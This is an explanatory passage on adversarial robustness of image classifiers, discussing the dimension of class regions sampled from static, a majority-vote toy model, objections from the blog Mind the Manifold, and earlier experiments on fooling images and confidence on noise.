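Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a 2NN dimension of about 150, far above the figures for photographs. Samples from most of their class regions still looked like noise. The samples' main directions of variation matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance. The samples also had more fine detail than photographs. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, whereas samples from standard networks have equal power at all frequencies, like static. Samples from robust networks fall between the two.

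Sampling some robust networks required adding noise or momentum to the search, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with misleading gradients, because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

### A majority vote labels static too

We can use the two-pattern model to check whether large class regions make a classifier fragile. With 1,001 informative bits that are each right 60% of the time, a five-vote lead gives the majority vote 88% confidence, above the 80% threshold. We calculate that 90% of uniformly random strings have a lead of at least five votes for one class or the other. Each class region therefore contains 45% of all strings and has a participation ratio of about 1,000 out of 1,001.

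Yet this classifier is the optimal robust one. It withstands 50 flips with an error of 0.07%. Moving a typical random string into the other class's region takes only about 15 flips, but moving a typical real sample takes about 100, because real samples are nowhere near random strings. Labelling static confidently does no harm here. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible unless the dimensions of machine regions fall to those of human concepts, but this example shows that their conclusion can't hold for every kind of data.

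The two kinds of fragility also have different remedies. When the evidence is spread over many weak bits, even the best classifier is fragile, and redrawing the regions cannot help. But static contains no evidence of a cat, so a network that labels it as one could drop that part of its cat region without misclassifying any photograph of a cat. This would make photographs of dogs harder to attack only if the dropped part lies near them.

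### What the correlations show about cause

Part of the correlation between dimension and distance comes from the sampling method. If a region is a tiny step away from static, samples that start as static barely change and keep the dimension of static. The blog Mind the Manifold tested this by starting from pictures of one uniform colour instead. The participation ratio dropped to about 3, the number of values that define a colour, and the 2NN dimension dropped to about 13. For a network that is easy to fool, the estimated dimension therefore largely reflects the starting pictures.

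This doesn't make the high figure wrong, because the region does contain all those variations of static, and a typical point of the cube looks like static. A long distance also doesn't automatically produce a low dimension. If a region lies beyond a flat boundary, the search pushes every sample in the same direction, and the participation ratio stays near 3,071 however far away the boundary is (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The low dimensions found for the robust networks are therefore a real property of those networks.

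Mind the Manifold makes two other objections. First, a region's dimension doesn't determine its volume, though the argument for exponentially many misclassified inputs relies on a link between them. A cube with sides of 0.9 has the same participation ratio as the full cube, 3,072, but only about $10^{-141}$ of its volume. Second, photographs of cats are only a small part of what people would call a cat. People still recognize a cat with static around it, and using such pictures raised both of the blog's estimates for the human region to about 250. That is close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks, though the comparison is crude.

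The choice of threshold may also matter. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant changes its confidence but not its answers, so its region at an 80% threshold grows or shrinks while its accuracy under attack stays the same. Robust ImageNet networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on photographs they classify correctly, compared with more than 85% for many standard networks. Samples that reach the 80% threshold on a robust network must therefore get higher confidence than most real photographs of the class. This could explain some of the drop in dimension and some of the recognizable dogs and horses.

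Earlier work with two of the same authors found the opposite trend among networks without adversarial training. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for confident inputs within randomly placed flat slices of image space. The fewer dimensions a slice needs to reliably meet the region of confident inputs, the higher that region's effective dimension. This dimension again exceeded 3,000 for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network. It was higher for networks that were wider, trained on more pictures, or trained on real rather than shuffled labels. Networks with higher-dimensional regions also coped better with random noise and with 15 common kinds of image corruption. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so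 the two findings are compatible, but a high dimension is not a defect in itself because it can accompany a better network.

One could test whether the size of these regions affects vulnerability by shrinking them and seeing whether attacks become harder. None of the 18 networks was trained with this aim, but two older experiments come close. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and the evolutionary algorithm kept finding new fooling images. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Neither experiment tested small changes to real pictures.

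Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the image that gets the highest confidence within 0.3 per pixel value of each one. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, without raising the error on real pictures. When an attacker could change each value of a test picture by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit, the training lowered average confidence on the attacked pictures from 100% to 63%. Confidence still separated attacked pictures from real ones hardly better than chance. The same training lowered confidence on attacked pictures to 37% on SVHN but left it at 86% on CIFAR-100.
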